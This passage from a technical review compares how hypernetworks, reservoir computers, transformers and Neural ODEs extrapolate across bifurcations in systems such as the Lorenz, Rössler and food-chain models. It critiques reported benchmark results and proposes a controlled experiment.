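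A small error in the speed or size of a limit cycle is enough to cause such a drop. For a circular cycle traced at constant speed, a normalised error of 0.2 corresponds to a 14 per cent error in radius, or to a lead or lag of about 2 per cent of a revolution. A surrogate that runs 1 per cent too fast crosses the threshold after little more than two revolutions, even if it traces the right curve. The Van der Pol period rises from about 10.2 at μ = 4 to 11.6 at μ = 5, so a forecaster that kept the speed of μ = 4 would fail at μ = 5 within a fraction of a revolution.

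The other tests are less clear-cut. The Rössler system,

dx/dt = −y − z, dy/dt = x + ay, dz/dt = b + z(x − c),

goes through a cascade of period doublings as c rises, and narrow windows of periodic motion interrupt the chaos that follows. The Finance system, a three-variable model of interest rates, investment and prices, can also be periodic or chaotic. In both systems, some bifurcation probably lies between the training and test values. The mean scores cannot separate its effect from that of an attractor that only changes size or speed. PHLieNet also loses its lead on the Rössler system outside the range, where the LSTM scores higher.

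Chua's circuit is an electronic oscillator with a component whose response is piecewise linear. In training, its parameter a ranges from 8.5 to 10.5, and the attractor goes through several bifurcations over that range. Even within this range, the score's standard deviation across test values is about 12, which is larger than its mean. Vlachas and colleagues explain that all models predict some attractors well and fail quickly near bifurcations.

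The extrapolation test for Chua's circuit goes only 0.1 to 0.4 beyond the training range. Even so, every version of PHLieNet scored below a convolutional forecaster that receives no parameter, which scored 4.4. Vlachas and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes in the attractor, which violate PHLieNet's smoothness assumption. Those changes cannot be the whole explanation, because the LSTM with p faced them too and kept more than two-thirds of its score. Another possible cause is that a forecaster without p infers the dynamics from its recent history, which it can still do outside the training range, whereas PHLieNet's forecaster uses weights generated for a parameter value on which the hypernetwork never trained.

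For three of the systems, Vlachas and colleagues also examined the learned embeddings, which lie roughly along a curve in the order of the control parameter. They conclude that PHLieNet gives a well-posed model at any parameter value, even outside the training range. However, the ordering is evidence only about the range where they measured it. The embeddings for a periodically forced Duffing oscillator are just as orderly, but Vlachas and colleagues omitted its extrapolation test because they considered extrapolation unreliable for that system with every method.

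### One model on both sides of the Lorenz transition

When the training data include both sides of a bifurcation, a single PHLieNet model can reproduce the dynamics on both sides. Vlachas and colleagues trained on 50 values of ρ between 10 and 35 and tested at ten values from 12 to 34. The mean time-to-threshold was 12.6 for PHLieNet, 10.4 for an LSTM that received the parameter p and 6.7 for an LSTM that did not. At ρ = 16, PHLieNet's rollouts ended near the correct fixed points, while the LSTMs did not converge. At ρ = 28, PHLieNet traced the two-lobed chaotic attractor.

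Most of the difference in the averages comes from the steady regime. At the five test values above the Hopf point, all models scored between 2.5 and 4.2. Given the reported overall means, PHLieNet must have averaged 21 to 23 at the five lower values, and the LSTM with p must have averaged 17 to 18.

Vlachas and colleagues also count ρ = 24 as a success on the chaotic attractor. However, the chaotic wandering becomes permanent only at ρ = 24.06, so the true motion at ρ = 24 is a long transient that eventually comes to rest. The test runs, which last only 30 time units, show that PHLieNet reproduces the wandering but not whether its trajectories also come to rest.

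### The reported failure at ρ from 36 to 40

Every model that Vlachas and colleagues tested failed for ρ from 36 to 40, just above the same training range and still in the chaotic regime. They attribute the failures to the attractor's greater complexity at higher ρ.

The attractor does become more intricate in one respect. *Wild pseudohyperbolic attractor in a four-dimensional Lorenz system* (2018) maps how the sequence of turns around the left and right lobes depends on the parameters. The map has regular strips with smooth borders near ρ = 28 but is blurred near ρ = 43, because the attractor has become a quasiattractor, a chaotic set in which tiny parameter changes can create stable periodic orbits. This affects long sequences of turns, but the surrogates crossed the error threshold after only three or four.

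Göbel and Cheng's results suggest a simpler explanation. The two to three Lyapunov times that their four weight generators, including PHLieNet and JEPAWG, lasted in this range amount to 2.0 to 2.5 time units. The largest Lyapunov exponent there is 1.13, compared with at most 1.06 in the training range. If a small initial error e₀ grows at rate λ, it reaches 0.2 at time

t = (1/λ) ln(0.2/e₀).

PHLieNet's score of 2.04 with λ = 1.13 corresponds to an e₀ of about 0.02. With the same e₀ and λ = 1.06, the score would be 2.17, so the faster error growth lowers the score by only about 0.1 time units. A surrogate with a tenth of the error would still reach only about 4.1. Any surrogate will therefore score low in this regime unless it is extremely accurate.

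Extrapolation probably makes the forecasts worse. Vlachas and colleagues' models lasted 2.5 to 4.2 time units in the chaotic part of the training range, somewhat longer than Göbel and Cheng's did outside it. By the same formula, an initial error about 2 to 11 times larger would account for the difference. This estimate is rough because Göbel and Cheng used 800 training values of ρ instead of 50, but it indicates a moderate loss of accuracy on top of ordinary chaotic error growth.

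These scores do not show whether the surrogates had the wrong attractor. In Göbel and Cheng's test, all of JEPAWG's rollouts and 99 per cent of PHLieNet's stayed within 1.5 times the extent of the true trajectories. This excludes divergence, but a surrogate that kept the attractor of ρ = 35 would also pass this test. Its lobes would be centred at z = 34 and x = ±9.5, whereas the true lobes at ρ = 40 are centred at z = 39 and x = ±10.2. Its Lyapunov exponent would also be within the 25 per cent tolerance that Göring and colleagues use.

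The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of states would detect this error. It can be compared with the distance between the true distributions at ρ = 35 and at the test value. The first distance should be much smaller than the second if the surrogate has learned how the attractor grows, and will be about the same if the surrogate has stopped responding to ρ. Göbel and Cheng do not report the first distance, so their results do not show whether the predicted attractor is wrong.

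### How JEPAWG generates weights

*Weight-Space Physics* (Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues, 2026) introduced JEPAWG for networks that generate samples of a quantum field on a lattice, and Göbel and Cheng adapted it to forecasting. JEPAWG learns from the weights of already trained networks, whereas PHLieNet learns from forecasting errors.

Göbel and Cheng first train one convolutional forecaster on the data from all parameter values, with p as an extra input. They then make 800 to 1,024 copies and fine-tune each on data from a single value of p. Two encoders convert p and the fine-tuned weights into separate lists of 16 numbers, and a small network, the predictor, learns to turn the first list into the second. A penalty keeps the lists from becoming the same for all values of p, which would make the prediction trivial. They then freeze these parts and train a decoder to turn the predicted list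 back into weights. To generate a forecaster for a new p, they need only the parameter encoder, the predictor and the decoder.

Training the decoder last is meant to keep irrelevant detail out of the 16 numbers. Göbel and colleagues argue that training it at the same time would make the weight encoder preserve quirks of individual networks that cannot be predicted from p.

The experiment tested JEPAWG on weights from two independently trained networks, each covering half of the parameter range, so the weights jumped at the boundary even though the physics varied smoothly. The quality measure was the effective sample size, the share of generated samples that remain useful after correcting for the network's errors. Inside the range, JEPAWG reached 0.88, compared with 0.33 and 0.40 for two kinds of autoencoder, which compress the weights without seeing the parameters. Its score fell to 0.56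 when one of the two parameters was outside the range and to 0.39 when both were. The advantage inside the range depended on first converting equivalent sets of weights to a standard form. Without this step, the autoencoders scored above 0.9 and JEPAWG scored 0.78.

For dynamical systems, the smoothness of the map from p to the weights seems to matter more than training the encoders jointly. On the Lorenz system, Göbel and Cheng left the encoders and predictor at their random initial values and trained only the decoder. Inside the range, this version scored 20.2, the same as the full JEPAWG. The scores differed only when they added ten irrelevant random parameters to the input, which lowered the random version to 18.5 and JEPAWG to 20.1.

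The generated weights forecast better than the fine-tuned weights that the decoder was trained to reproduce. On the Rössler system, the generated networks had a time-to-threshold of 47, compared with 15 for the fine-tuned ones. Göbel and Cheng suggest that each fine-tuned network contains noise from its own training run, which the smooth decoder cannot reproduce and so averages out.

This experiment also shows that one-step accuracy can be misleading. Fine-tuning reduced the one-step squared error on the Rössler system to about a third of the shared network's, but the time-to-threshold also fell to about a third, from 42 to 15.

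### Which generator extrapolates better in which regime

Göbel and Cheng trained both hypernetworks on the same parameter ranges. The table gives the mean over five training runs and omits the Brusselator test near its fixed point, whose scores they consider uninformative. "Bounded" is the share of rollouts that stayed within 1.5 times the true extent.

| Test values | True behaviour | JEPAWG score | PHLieNet score | JEPAWG bounded | PHLieNet bounded |
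|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler, c from 1.8 to 2.8 | Shrinking limit cycle | 42.7 ± 12.5 | 7.0 ± 2.3 | 66% | 49% |
| Brusselator, b from 4.2 to 4.8 | Growing limit cycle | 5.7 ± 3.3 | 3.2 ± 1.1 | 100% | 70% |
| Lorenz, ρ from 5 to 9 | Fixed points | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 15.5 ± 4.2 | 54% | 97% |
| Rössler, c from 9.2 to 10.2 | Chaos | 9.1 ± 0.9 | 15.7 ± 1.7 | 100% | 93% |
| Lorenz, ρ from 36 to 40 | Chaos | 2.03 ± 0.09 | 2.04 ± 0.22 | 100% | 99% |

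JEPAWG does better on limit cycles that keep changing because it continues the trend in the weights. One revolution of the Rössler cycle takes about six time units, so JEPAWG follows the true state for about seven revolutions and PHLieNet for about one. PHLieNet's weights respond less and less to p outside the range, so its cycle shrinks less than the true one, and errors in speed add up with every revolution. On the Brusselator, JEPAWG's lead is less certain because the two scores overlap. The lead disappears once the growing cycle leaves the region of state space that the training data covered.

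At a fixed point, a lag in p causes only a constant offset, which can stay below the threshold indefinitely. Göbel and Cheng credit PHLieNet's lead on the Lorenz system to its saturation, but frozen weights would probably not have been enough. A forecaster that kept the fixed points of ρ = 10 would settle about 2.2 units from the true ones at ρ = 8, where an offset of about 1 crosses the threshold. PHLieNet's weights are not yet frozen at these distances. At ρ = 5, the average anchor position has moved about three-quarters as far as a linear extrapolation from the edge would take it. PHLieNet probably succeeds because it continues the trend at a reduced rate.

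JEPAWG fails there because its generated vector field moves the fixed point or removes it. The slowest disturbance near the fixed points decays at a rate of about 0.65, so an error of 0.65 in that direction of the vector field shifts the point by about 1. Such an error is small compared with the rates of change on the chaotic attractor, which reach many tens of units. The two autoencoders, whose weights also follow the trend outside the range, scored only 4.3 and 5.6. This suggests that the failure comes from how the weights extrapolate and not from something specific to JEPAWG's training.

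PHLieNet's lead in the chaotic Rössler test may reflect a smaller relative change in the parameter c. It rises at most 13 per cent above the training range, compared with a fall of up to 40 per cent below it, so a lag matters less. The scores also overstate performance because errors grow slowly in this system, whose largest Lyapunov exponent is 0.11. PHLieNet's 15.7 time units are only about 1.7 Lyapunov times, fewer than on the Lorenz system at ρ from 36 to 40.

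Outside the training range, the retrained PHLieNet did much worse on the Rössler system than the original, which scored 29.3. Göbel and Cheng average over five training runs, while Vlachas and colleagues report the run with the lowest validation error out of five. The two groups may also have tested at different distances from the training range. The size of JEPAWG's lead on the shrinking cycle therefore needs to be confirmed with PHLieNet's original set-up.

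That test crosses a bifurcation, although Göbel and Cheng describe it only as a limit cycle that keeps changing. *Period doubling in the Rossler system* (2007) places the first two period doublings at c = 2.832 and c = 3.837 for the same equations and fixed parameters. Training starts at c = 3, where the cycle closes after two loops. All the test values lie below 2.832, where it closes after one. JEPAWG's best extrapolation result is therefore on a regime absent from its training data.

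The two loops merge gradually as c falls towards the critical value. A surrogate that kept two slightly different loops could therefore still stay below the error threshold, so the score does not show whether JEPAWG predicted the merger. The successive maxima of x in JEPAWG's rollouts would show this, because they should all be equal if the cycle has one loop and alternate between two values if it has two.

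## Benchmark experiments: predicting transitions absent from training

In most of the hypernetwork tests, the training range contained the bifurcation or the test values stayed away from it. Other experiments use training values from only one side of a known transition and test whether the surrogate changes regime on the other side. Reservoir computers and Neural ODEs have often changed regime there, while two studies of transformers reached opposite results.

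### Reservoir computers that predict collapse

Kong, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, gave a reservoir computer the parameter channel described earlier and tested it on systems that collapse. In closed loop, the reservoir's own output W_out r replaces the measured state u. Leaving aside the squaring of half the entries, the update is then

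r(next) = (1 − α) r + α tanh[(W + V W_out) r + k w (p + b)].

The matrix that multiplies r is the same at every parameter value, so the parameter only shifts each unit along its tanh curve.

Neural networks had reproduced bifurcation diagrams before, for example in *Inferring the dynamics of oscillatory systems using recurrent neural networks* (Cestnik and Abel, 2019). *Teaching recurrent neural networks to infer global temporal structure from local examples* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2021) extrapolated bifurcations beyond the training range at about the same time as Kong and colleagues.

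Kong and colleagues trained reservoirs on three parameter values per system, all of which produce sustained chaos. For the food chain, training at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 gave a predicted critical value of 0.9997 ± 0.0004 over 500 random reservoirs, against a true value of 0.99976. The second system is a four-variable model of a power grid, in which the voltage collapses once a load parameter exceeds 2.9898256. The average prediction was off by 2 per cent of the distance between this value and the nearest training value. The third is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of flame fronts in which irregular patterns give way to a regular travelling wave. By the same measure, 74 per cent of 250 reservoirs had errors within 5 per cent, and 98 per cent had errors within 10 per cent. The first two transitions lie beyond the last training value by about half the width of the training range,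 and the third by the full width.

Individual reservoirs are less reliable than these averages. At K = 1.0, just past the collapse, more than a fifth of the food-chain reservoirs should still show sustained chaos if their predictions are normally distributed. Reservoirs run past their own critical values survived for about 1,350 time units on average before collapsing, close to the true 1,330. But Kong and colleagues warn that such averages are generally right only to an order of magnitude, and many of their power-grid reservoirs survived twice as long as the real system.

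Predicting an attractor's destruction from data on the intact attractor can require little knowledge of unseen states, as the logistic map x → px(1 − x) shows. The largest value it can produce from a state between 0 and 1 is p/4. When p exceeds 4, the map sends a few states near x = 0.5 above 1, and they never return. Kong and colleagues found a similar one-humped curve in the food chain when they plotted each local minimum of the predator density against the next. Beyond the critical K, a small gap opens near the top of the hump, and trajectories escape through it. A surrogate that extrapolates the height of the hump can therefore predict the escape without knowing where trajectories go next. This fits the results, in which the reservoirs found the critical value but predicted the wrong final state.

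The method needs careful tuning. Kong and colleagues searched automatically over seven settings, including k and b, and kept the best of every five random reservoirs, using only data from before the transition for both choices. When they tuned on one fixed pair of training and validation sets, the predicted critical value rose to between 1.0005 and 1.0010, an error of 8 to 13 per cent of the extrapolated distance. Measurement noise also had to stay below about 0.001, or half a per cent of the smallest oscillations. In another test, K drifted from 0.96 to 0.99 during a single training run, as it might in nature, and the prediction was 1.000 ± 0.002. The preprint, Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), also covers the Ikeda map, a model of light in an optical cavity, where the collapse was predicted at 1.00 ± 0.01 and occurs at 1.0027.

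### How the trained reservoir bifurcates

The closed-loop equation is a dynamical system with a parameter, so one can look for its bifurcations directly. Sisodia and Jalan (2024), in *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer*, computed the equation's fixed point and the eigenvalues of the Jacobian there. In discrete time, a fixed point is stable if all these eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle.

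Their main example is a pair of coupled oscillators that stop oscillating when the coupling strength falls below 3.6, at a Hopf bifurcation. They trained a reservoir of 300 units at coupling strengths of 3.65, 3.7 and 3.75, where the system oscillates. As they lowered the coupling strength, one pair of complex eigenvalues entered the unit circle at about 3.62 and the reservoir came to rest. This is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete-time counterpart of a Hopf bifurcation. The angle at which the eigenvalues cross the circle sets the reservoir's oscillation frequency, which closely matched the true frequency. The error of 0.02 in the critical value is large relative to the extrapolation, at 40 per cent of the distance from 3.6 to the nearest training value.

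The same system has a second transition at a parameter value of 1, where its motion acquires two independent frequencies. A reservoir trained on that side had two pairs of eigenvalues that crossed the unit circle one after the other. A reservoir with only 50 units and otherwise the same settings had no Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, and its predictions failed.

A reservoir that predicts a transition correctly therefore goes through a matching transition itself. The eigenvalues do not explain why a reservoir fitted to data from only one side of the transition places it nearly correctly. Sisodia and Jalan leave the analysis of boundary crises, the type of transition Kong and colleagues studied, to future work.

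### Transformers that missed the collapse

Zhai and colleagues tested a transformer on the same task. It takes up to 512 past states as input, each with the parameter appended, and predicts the next state. Its attention layers set how much each past state contributes to the prediction. The transformer has about five million trainable weights, compared with roughly a thousand for a reservoir, and needed about a million training points, compared with 1,000 to 10,000.

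They used the three systems of Kong and colleagues and the Ikeda map, with three training values for each. They trained each kind of model 50 times and ran every trained model from 20 different warm-ups. In each run they started the parameter just above the true critical value and raised it until the model collapsed or the search range ended. The table gives the share of runs that collapsed and the average parameter value at collapse.

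| System | True critical value | Reservoir, share | Reservoir, value | Transformer, share | Transformer, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 100% | 0.99986 | 38% | 1.14958 |
| Power grid | 2.98983 | 100% | 2.98983 | 0.1% | 3.02578 |
| Ikeda map | 1.0027 | 100% | 1.0073 | 0% | None |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 200.04 | 94% | 200.163 | 30% | 200.332 |

When a transformer trained on the food chain did collapse, its collapse point was about 16 times as far from the last training value as the real system's. The factor was almost 800 for the power grid but only 1.14 for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

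Zhai and colleagues write in their text that transformers never predicted a collapse, but their table gives 38 per cent. Both could be correct if the text refers to values just past the critical one, such as K = 1.0, and the table to the whole search range. For the power grid, the text gives 0.2 per cent and the table 0.1 per cent. The table is probably right, because elsewhere in the paper they report one collapse in 1,000 runs.

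Zhai and colleagues also searched further for transformers than for reservoirs, which raises both the transformers' share of collapses and the average value at which they collapse. The collapse rate also leaves out false alarms below the critical value, and Kong and colleagues' figures imply that about half of all food-chain reservoirs collapse too early. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of model is far too large for the search procedure to explain.

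Zhai and colleagues increased the number of training values to 27 for the food chain, 21 for the power grid and 31 for the Ikeda map, over similar ranges. They also varied the transformer's size from 0.67 million to 15 million weights. The transformer still did not predict collapse with either change. Two large pretrained forecasting models, PANDA and Chronos-2, also failed, but they could not reproduce sustained chaotic motion even in the safe regime, so little can be inferred from their failure about parameter extrapolation.

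### A small transformer that continued a cascade

*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for a transformer with 8,304 weights. The model receives the parameter and the current state as separate tokens and predicts the next state. The training data come from the logistic map with p between 2 and 3, where the state eventually settles on a fixed point. Runs start anywhere between 0.01 and 0.99 and average about five steps, so the data are mostly transients that cover almost the whole state space.

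As p rises above 3, the real map goes through a cascade of period doublings and becomes chaotic at about 3.57. The trained transformer did the same, and a numerical check confirmed seven of its doublings, up to a cycle of 128 steps. The gaps between its successive doublings shrank by a factor that reached 4.6687, compared with 4.6691 for the real map at the same stage.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the factor approaches the Feigenbaum constant, about 4.6692, for a broad class of smooth one-humped maps whose peak is shaped like a parabola. A surrogate in this class approaches the same factor even if its doublings occur at the wrong parameter values. Here, the first doubling occurred at 2.969 instead of 3, and the seventh at 3.510 instead of 3.570. The surrogate therefore oscillated in a small part of its training range where the real map settles to a fixed point.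 In two further training runs, the doublings shifted by different amounts, and in one of those runs they shifted in the opposite direction.

A second map in the same paper, x → 1 − p|x|⁴, has a much flatter peak and a factor of about 7.28. The same network, trained on parameter values before the first doubling, learned a smooth hump that fitted the training data, but its peak was wrongly shaped like a parabola. It produced only one confirmed doubling, while the same check found six in the real map.

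The logistic map is also an unusually easy case. Its right-hand side is p times a fixed function of x, so it is linear in p at every x, and the training runs cover nearly every x. By the data-coverage criteria discussed earlier, the main unknown is whether the network continues this linear dependence to new values of p. The cascade appeared even when training covered only p from 2 to 2.5, although the errors in the long-run distribution were more than three times as large.

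### Lorenz models and the choice of training region

For the Lorenz system, *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* uses a much larger transformer, with 525,824 weights. The paper varies both ρ and σ and trains the model only on parameter pairs whose trajectory ends at a fixed point. On a grid of 625 pairs, with ρ from 10 to 50 and σ from 5 to 20, the model correctly classified 593 as settling or not settling. Always predicting "not settling" would get at least 375 right. The model also predicted the correct sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent at each of ten selected pairs.

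Many of the chaotic pairs in this test lie between training values, so the surrogate can interpolate to them. At ρ = 28, according to the Hopf bifurcation formula, the fixed points are unstable only for σ between about 6.5 and 15.9, while the training values of σ were drawn from 0.5 to 60. The grid and the displayed model were chosen after the results on a larger domain were known, so the paper calls the figure an illustration that such a model exists. On that larger domain, the models missed most periodic regimes. The best of four found 149 of 358 period-two cases and 6 of 139 period-four cases, and none found any of the 22 period-eight cases.

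A more controlled experiment varied only ρ and compared training regions. Each transformer trained on 512 runs and was tested on four trajectories at ρ = 28 and four at ρ = 32, where the real system keeps switching between its two lobes.

| Training values of ρ | Behaviour in training | Test runs that kept switching | Distribution error at ρ = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Rest at the origin | 0 of 8 | 2.34 |
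| 1 to 13.93 | Steady rolls | 0 of 8 | 1.74 |
| 13.93 to 24.06 | Steady rolls after possible chaotic wandering | 8 of 8 | 0.20 |
| All three regions | All of these | 8 of 8 | 0.10 |

The errors are Wasserstein distances averaged over coordinates. Only the models trained on data containing transient chaos produced sustained chaos. Distance in parameter value may also matter, because the second training region ends much further from the test values than the third. Each condition has only one training run, so the experiment supports a role for transient chaos but doesn't separate its effect from that of parameter distance.

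The same paper tests a system with coexisting attractors, in which the distance R of the state from the origin follows dR/dt = R(μ₁ + μ₂R² − R⁴). In the training range every trajectory shrinks to the origin, but the starting states extend as far as the largest limit cycle in the test range. All 36 test runs ended in the right kind of attractor. Eight used parameter values from the training region, and the other 28 lay beyond the bifurcations, some where a fixed point and a limit cycle coexist. The predicted stability boundary was off by up to 0.056 in μ₁, and in a finer scan a few runs close to the boundaries ended at the wrong attractor.

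### Neural ODEs and polynomial models

van Tegelen, van Voorn and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Learning and Extrapolating System Dynamics Across Bifurcations*, gave a Neural ODE the parameter as an extra input. For the Lorenz system they trained on eight values of ρ from 5 to 22.5, with two runs of 5 time units at each. The model became chaotic at close to the right value of ρ, although the shape of its chaotic trajectories was not exact. Half of the training values lie in the region of transient chaos, as in the successful transformer runs.

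Their Rössler test trains the model on chaotic motion and has it predict regular motion. The training data are one run on the attractor at each of ten values of c from 4.5 to 5.4. Below that range, the model reproduced limit cycles and period doublings at slightly shifted values of c. It also produced an extra doubling near c = 3.35. This may be a misplaced version of the real first doubling, which occurs at c = 2.832, below the plotted range's lower limit of c = 3.

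The third system is a predator–prey model with a harvesting parameter α. The populations settle to constant values when α is below 0.67 and oscillate when α is between 0.67 and about 0.71. At about 0.71, the limit cycle runs into two saddles on the zero-predator axis in a global (heteroclinic) bifurcation, and both populations die out. van Tegelen and colleagues added a penalty on motion across the axes, which gave the model some prior knowledge of where the collapse begins.

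They repeated the training with five random seeds for each dataset. Each error below is the average error in the smallest prey population plus the average error in the largest.

| Training data | Error | Prediction of the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Five values of α from 0.62 to 0.70, two starts each | 0.036 | Every seed |
| Limit cycles only, α from 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.074 | Some seeds |
| Steady states only, α from 0.61 to 0.65 | 0.092 | No seed |
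| Three values of α instead of five | 0.072 | Every seed |
| One start instead of two | 0.087 | Generally, but at too low an α |
| Ten values of α instead of five | 0.033 | Little change |
| Measurement noise of 0.05 | 0.054 | Regimes found, locations varied |
| Measurement noise of 0.2 | 0.059 | Regimes found, onset of cycles less precise |

Models trained only on steady states predicted the onset of oscillation but not the collapse. Van Tegelen and colleagues attribute this failure to missing information about the saddles, which at α = 0.7 lie at prey densities of about 0.12 and 0.66. Large limit cycles pass near both saddles, while trajectories that spiral into a steady state are less likely to approach the lower one. Distance from the training data could again explain the failure instead, since the collapse lies 0.06 beyond the last steady-state training value but only 0.01 beyond the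 last value in the main dataset.

The models had no stable state at zero because no training run ended there. Like the reservoirs, they predicted a collapse but not the correct state after it.

Köglmayr and Räth (2024, *Scientific Reports*) gave a parameter input to a next-generation reservoir, whose fixed functions of recent states are usually polynomials. Their model extrapolated both the transitions and the dynamics after them. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* tests a simpler model of this kind, a polynomial in p and the current state. On the logistic map, a third-degree polynomial had an average distribution error of 0.002 outside the training range, about as small as the sampling error, while the transformer's was 0.028. The logistic map is itself such a polynomial, so the fit only had to find the right coefficients. A seventh-degree polynomial did equally well on the map x → p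 sin(πx), which is not a polynomial but is close to one on the interval from 0 to 1. Good performance on such maps does not guarantee good performance on the Ikeda map, whose nested exponential has no short polynomial form.

### Falling one-step error, rising closed-loop error

Between 6,000 and 10,000 updates of training on the logistic map, the transformer's one-step predictions improved while its long-run predictions got worse. The mean squared one-step error outside the training range fell from 0.0011 to 0.00024, while the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true long-run distributions rose from 0.030 to 0.087. The cascade was present throughout, and the distance had fallen back to 0.035 by the end of training at 20,000 updates. These figures come from one training run.

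The slope of the map determines whether a cycle is stable, but squared error does not measure it. At the logistic map's fixed point the slope is 2 − p, and the first doubling occurs where it reaches −1. In the trained transformer it reached −1 at p = 2.969, where the true slope is −0.969, so a slope error of 0.03 started the oscillation too early. Small shifts matter even more in the chaotic regime, because narrow windows of periodic motion interrupt the chaos. At p = 3.9, the final model settled into a cycle of three steps, while the real map is chaotic.

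The other experiments also show that forecast accuracy at the training values, even over several steps, is a poor guide to which model will extrapolate. Of the four Lorenz models with two varying parameters, the one with the lowest one-step error was also the least stable. Only 1,173 of its 2,304 rollouts stayed finite, compared with 2,225 for the next most accurate model. In the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, adding a constant offset to the transformer's parameter input reduced its error over several Lyapunov times on the food chain from 0.026 to 0.020, but its share of predicted collapses fell from 38 per cent to zero.

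Van Tegelen and colleagues train neural ODEs by integrating the learned field over a segment of up to 20 or 40 data points, depending on the system, and comparing the whole segment with the data. Unlike one-step training, this penalises errors that build up over several steps. They did not compare the two methods, so we don't know how much training on segments contributed to their results.

### Differences that could explain the conflict

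| Experiment | Training values | States in the training data | State variables | Unseen transition | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, food chain | 3 | Long chaotic runs | 3 | Chaos to collapse | For each system, at the training values |
| Zhai and colleagues, transformer on food chain | 3, later 27 | Long chaotic runs | 3 | Chaos to collapse | One configuration for three systems |
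| *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos*, logistic map | Any value from 2 to 3 | Short transients from almost every state | 1 | Fixed point to cycles and chaos | Fixed settings |
| van Tegelen and colleagues, Lorenz | 8 | Transients from two starts | 3 | Fixed points to chaos | On a value outside the range used for fitting |
| van Tegelen and colleagues, Rössler | 10 | Chaotic attractor only | 3 | Chaos to cycles | On a value outside the range used for fitting |
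| van Tegelen and colleagues, predator–prey | 5 | Transients and cycles from two starts | 2 | Cycles to collapse | On a value outside the range used for fitting |

Data coverage explains the differences between training regions in the Lorenz and predator–prey experiments well. It does not explain the gap between reservoirs and transformers on the food chain, because both trained on chaotic runs at the same values of K. The Rössler result also shows that a surrogate can extrapolate from a chaotic attractor without transients. Coverage can still help explain why a transformer did well on the logistic map and badly on the food chain.

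The transformers that succeeded also faced a different type of transition: they had to predict new oscillations or chaos, whereas those that failed had to predict the loss of an attractor. The logistic experiment could not have shown an escape, because it clips every prediction to the interval from 0 to 1 and stops at p = 4, where escape begins. Its success is therefore not evidence that the same network would predict a boundary crisis.

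Training noise may be the most important uncontrolled difference. Zhai and colleagues list a noise level of 0.05 for the transformer, but do not specify whether it also applies to the parameter input. If it does, it exceeds the spacing between training values in three of the four systems (0.01 for the food chain, 0.00005 for the power grid and 0.03 for the Ikeda map). The transformer would then gain little accuracy from using the parameter. Noise on the states alone could also hide the small changes that the parameter causes, and Kong and colleagues found that their food-chain reservoirs tolerated measurement noise only up to about 0.001. Using more training values over a similar range, as Zhai and colleagues did, would not help, because it narrows the spacing further.

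The results partly fit this explanation. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky training values are one unit apart, and the transformers that collapsed did so at nearly the right value. The power grid has the most closely spaced training values and the largest relative error. The Ikeda map does not fit, because its training values are more widely spaced than the food chain's, yet no transformer collapsed. This failure may have a different cause, since the transformer also forecast the Ikeda map poorly at the training values, with four times the reservoir's error.

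The size of the parameter input alone is a less convincing explanation, because the reservoir still predicts the power grid's collapse when, with its settings, a parameter step of 0.00005 changes the value inside the tanh by at most 0.00017.

A long history gives the transformer another way to make predictions without using the parameter. The 512 past states cover ten cycles of the food chain, which is probably enough to distinguish K = 0.97 from K = 0.99 without the K input. During a test, the warm-up may then match a safe regime while the parameter input corresponds to a collapse. A transformer that relies on its history would continue to oscillate, as these did. The logistic transformer received only one state, so it had to use p. A reservoir also retains some history in its internal state, but the search over k and b can adjust the parameter's influence.

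Tuning could also contribute. The reservoirs were tuned separately for each system, while the transformer used one configuration for three systems. Van Tegelen and colleagues chose settings for their Neural ODEs by accuracy at a parameter value outside the fitting range, which directly rewards extrapolation. These models might do less well if tuned only inside that range.

### Whether attention is the cause

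Zhai and colleagues suggest that the transformer fails because of its architecture. They argue that attention is insensitive to the order of its inputs and that the network is a fixed function of a finite history, whereas a reservoir is itself a dynamical system. They present this argument as heuristic, and several results count against it.

A transformer in closed loop is also a dynamical system, whose state is the list of recent values in its window. The Neural ODEs extrapolated despite having no internal memory. So did an ordinary network without attention or memory in *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos*. That network had 8,577 weights, produced seven period doublings on the logistic map and reached a factor of 4.6683. Attention therefore neither prevented extrapolation on this map nor was necessary for it.

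The parameter can also influence the state through attention. In the logistic transformer, this is the only route, because the parameter is a separate token. Blocking this route in the second layer removed the cascade and raised the distribution error from 0.035 to 0.606. Training with shuffled parameter labels produced no cascade in any of three runs.

These results do not rule out attention over long histories as a cause of failure, because an input of one state and one parameter token has no order of past states for attention to lose. The same transformers did much worse with 255 past states than with four, but they were trained on sequences of at most 28 states, and most of them had already become inaccurate inside the training range. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of a long history from the effect of an unfamiliar input length.

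### An experiment that could decide

*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* proposes comparing a network that receives the parameter appended to each state, as in the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, with one that receives it in a separate token. Both versions would use the same architecture, number of weights, training samples, optimiser and history length. The first would also include a dummy token so that both have the same number of tokens. This would isolate the effect of how the parameter enters, but testing the explanations above would also require varying the noise and the history.

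The food chain, with the original three values of K, would be a suitable test system. One would train transformers on histories of either one state or 512 states, each with and without noise, and in some of the noisy runs leave the parameter input free of noise. A network without attention should receive the same histories, and a reservoir should receive the same noise. Every model should then run for the same length of time at the same fixed set of K values on both sides of 0.99976, so that early collapses count as errors.

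If the transformers predict the collapse once the noise is removed, the original comparison mainly measured the effect of noise. If shortening the history helps, the problem is that past states make the parameter redundant, and a network without attention should fail the same way with 512 states. Attention would be the likely cause only if the transformers kept failing without noise while the network without attention succeeded with the same history.

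## Larger simulations and measured systems

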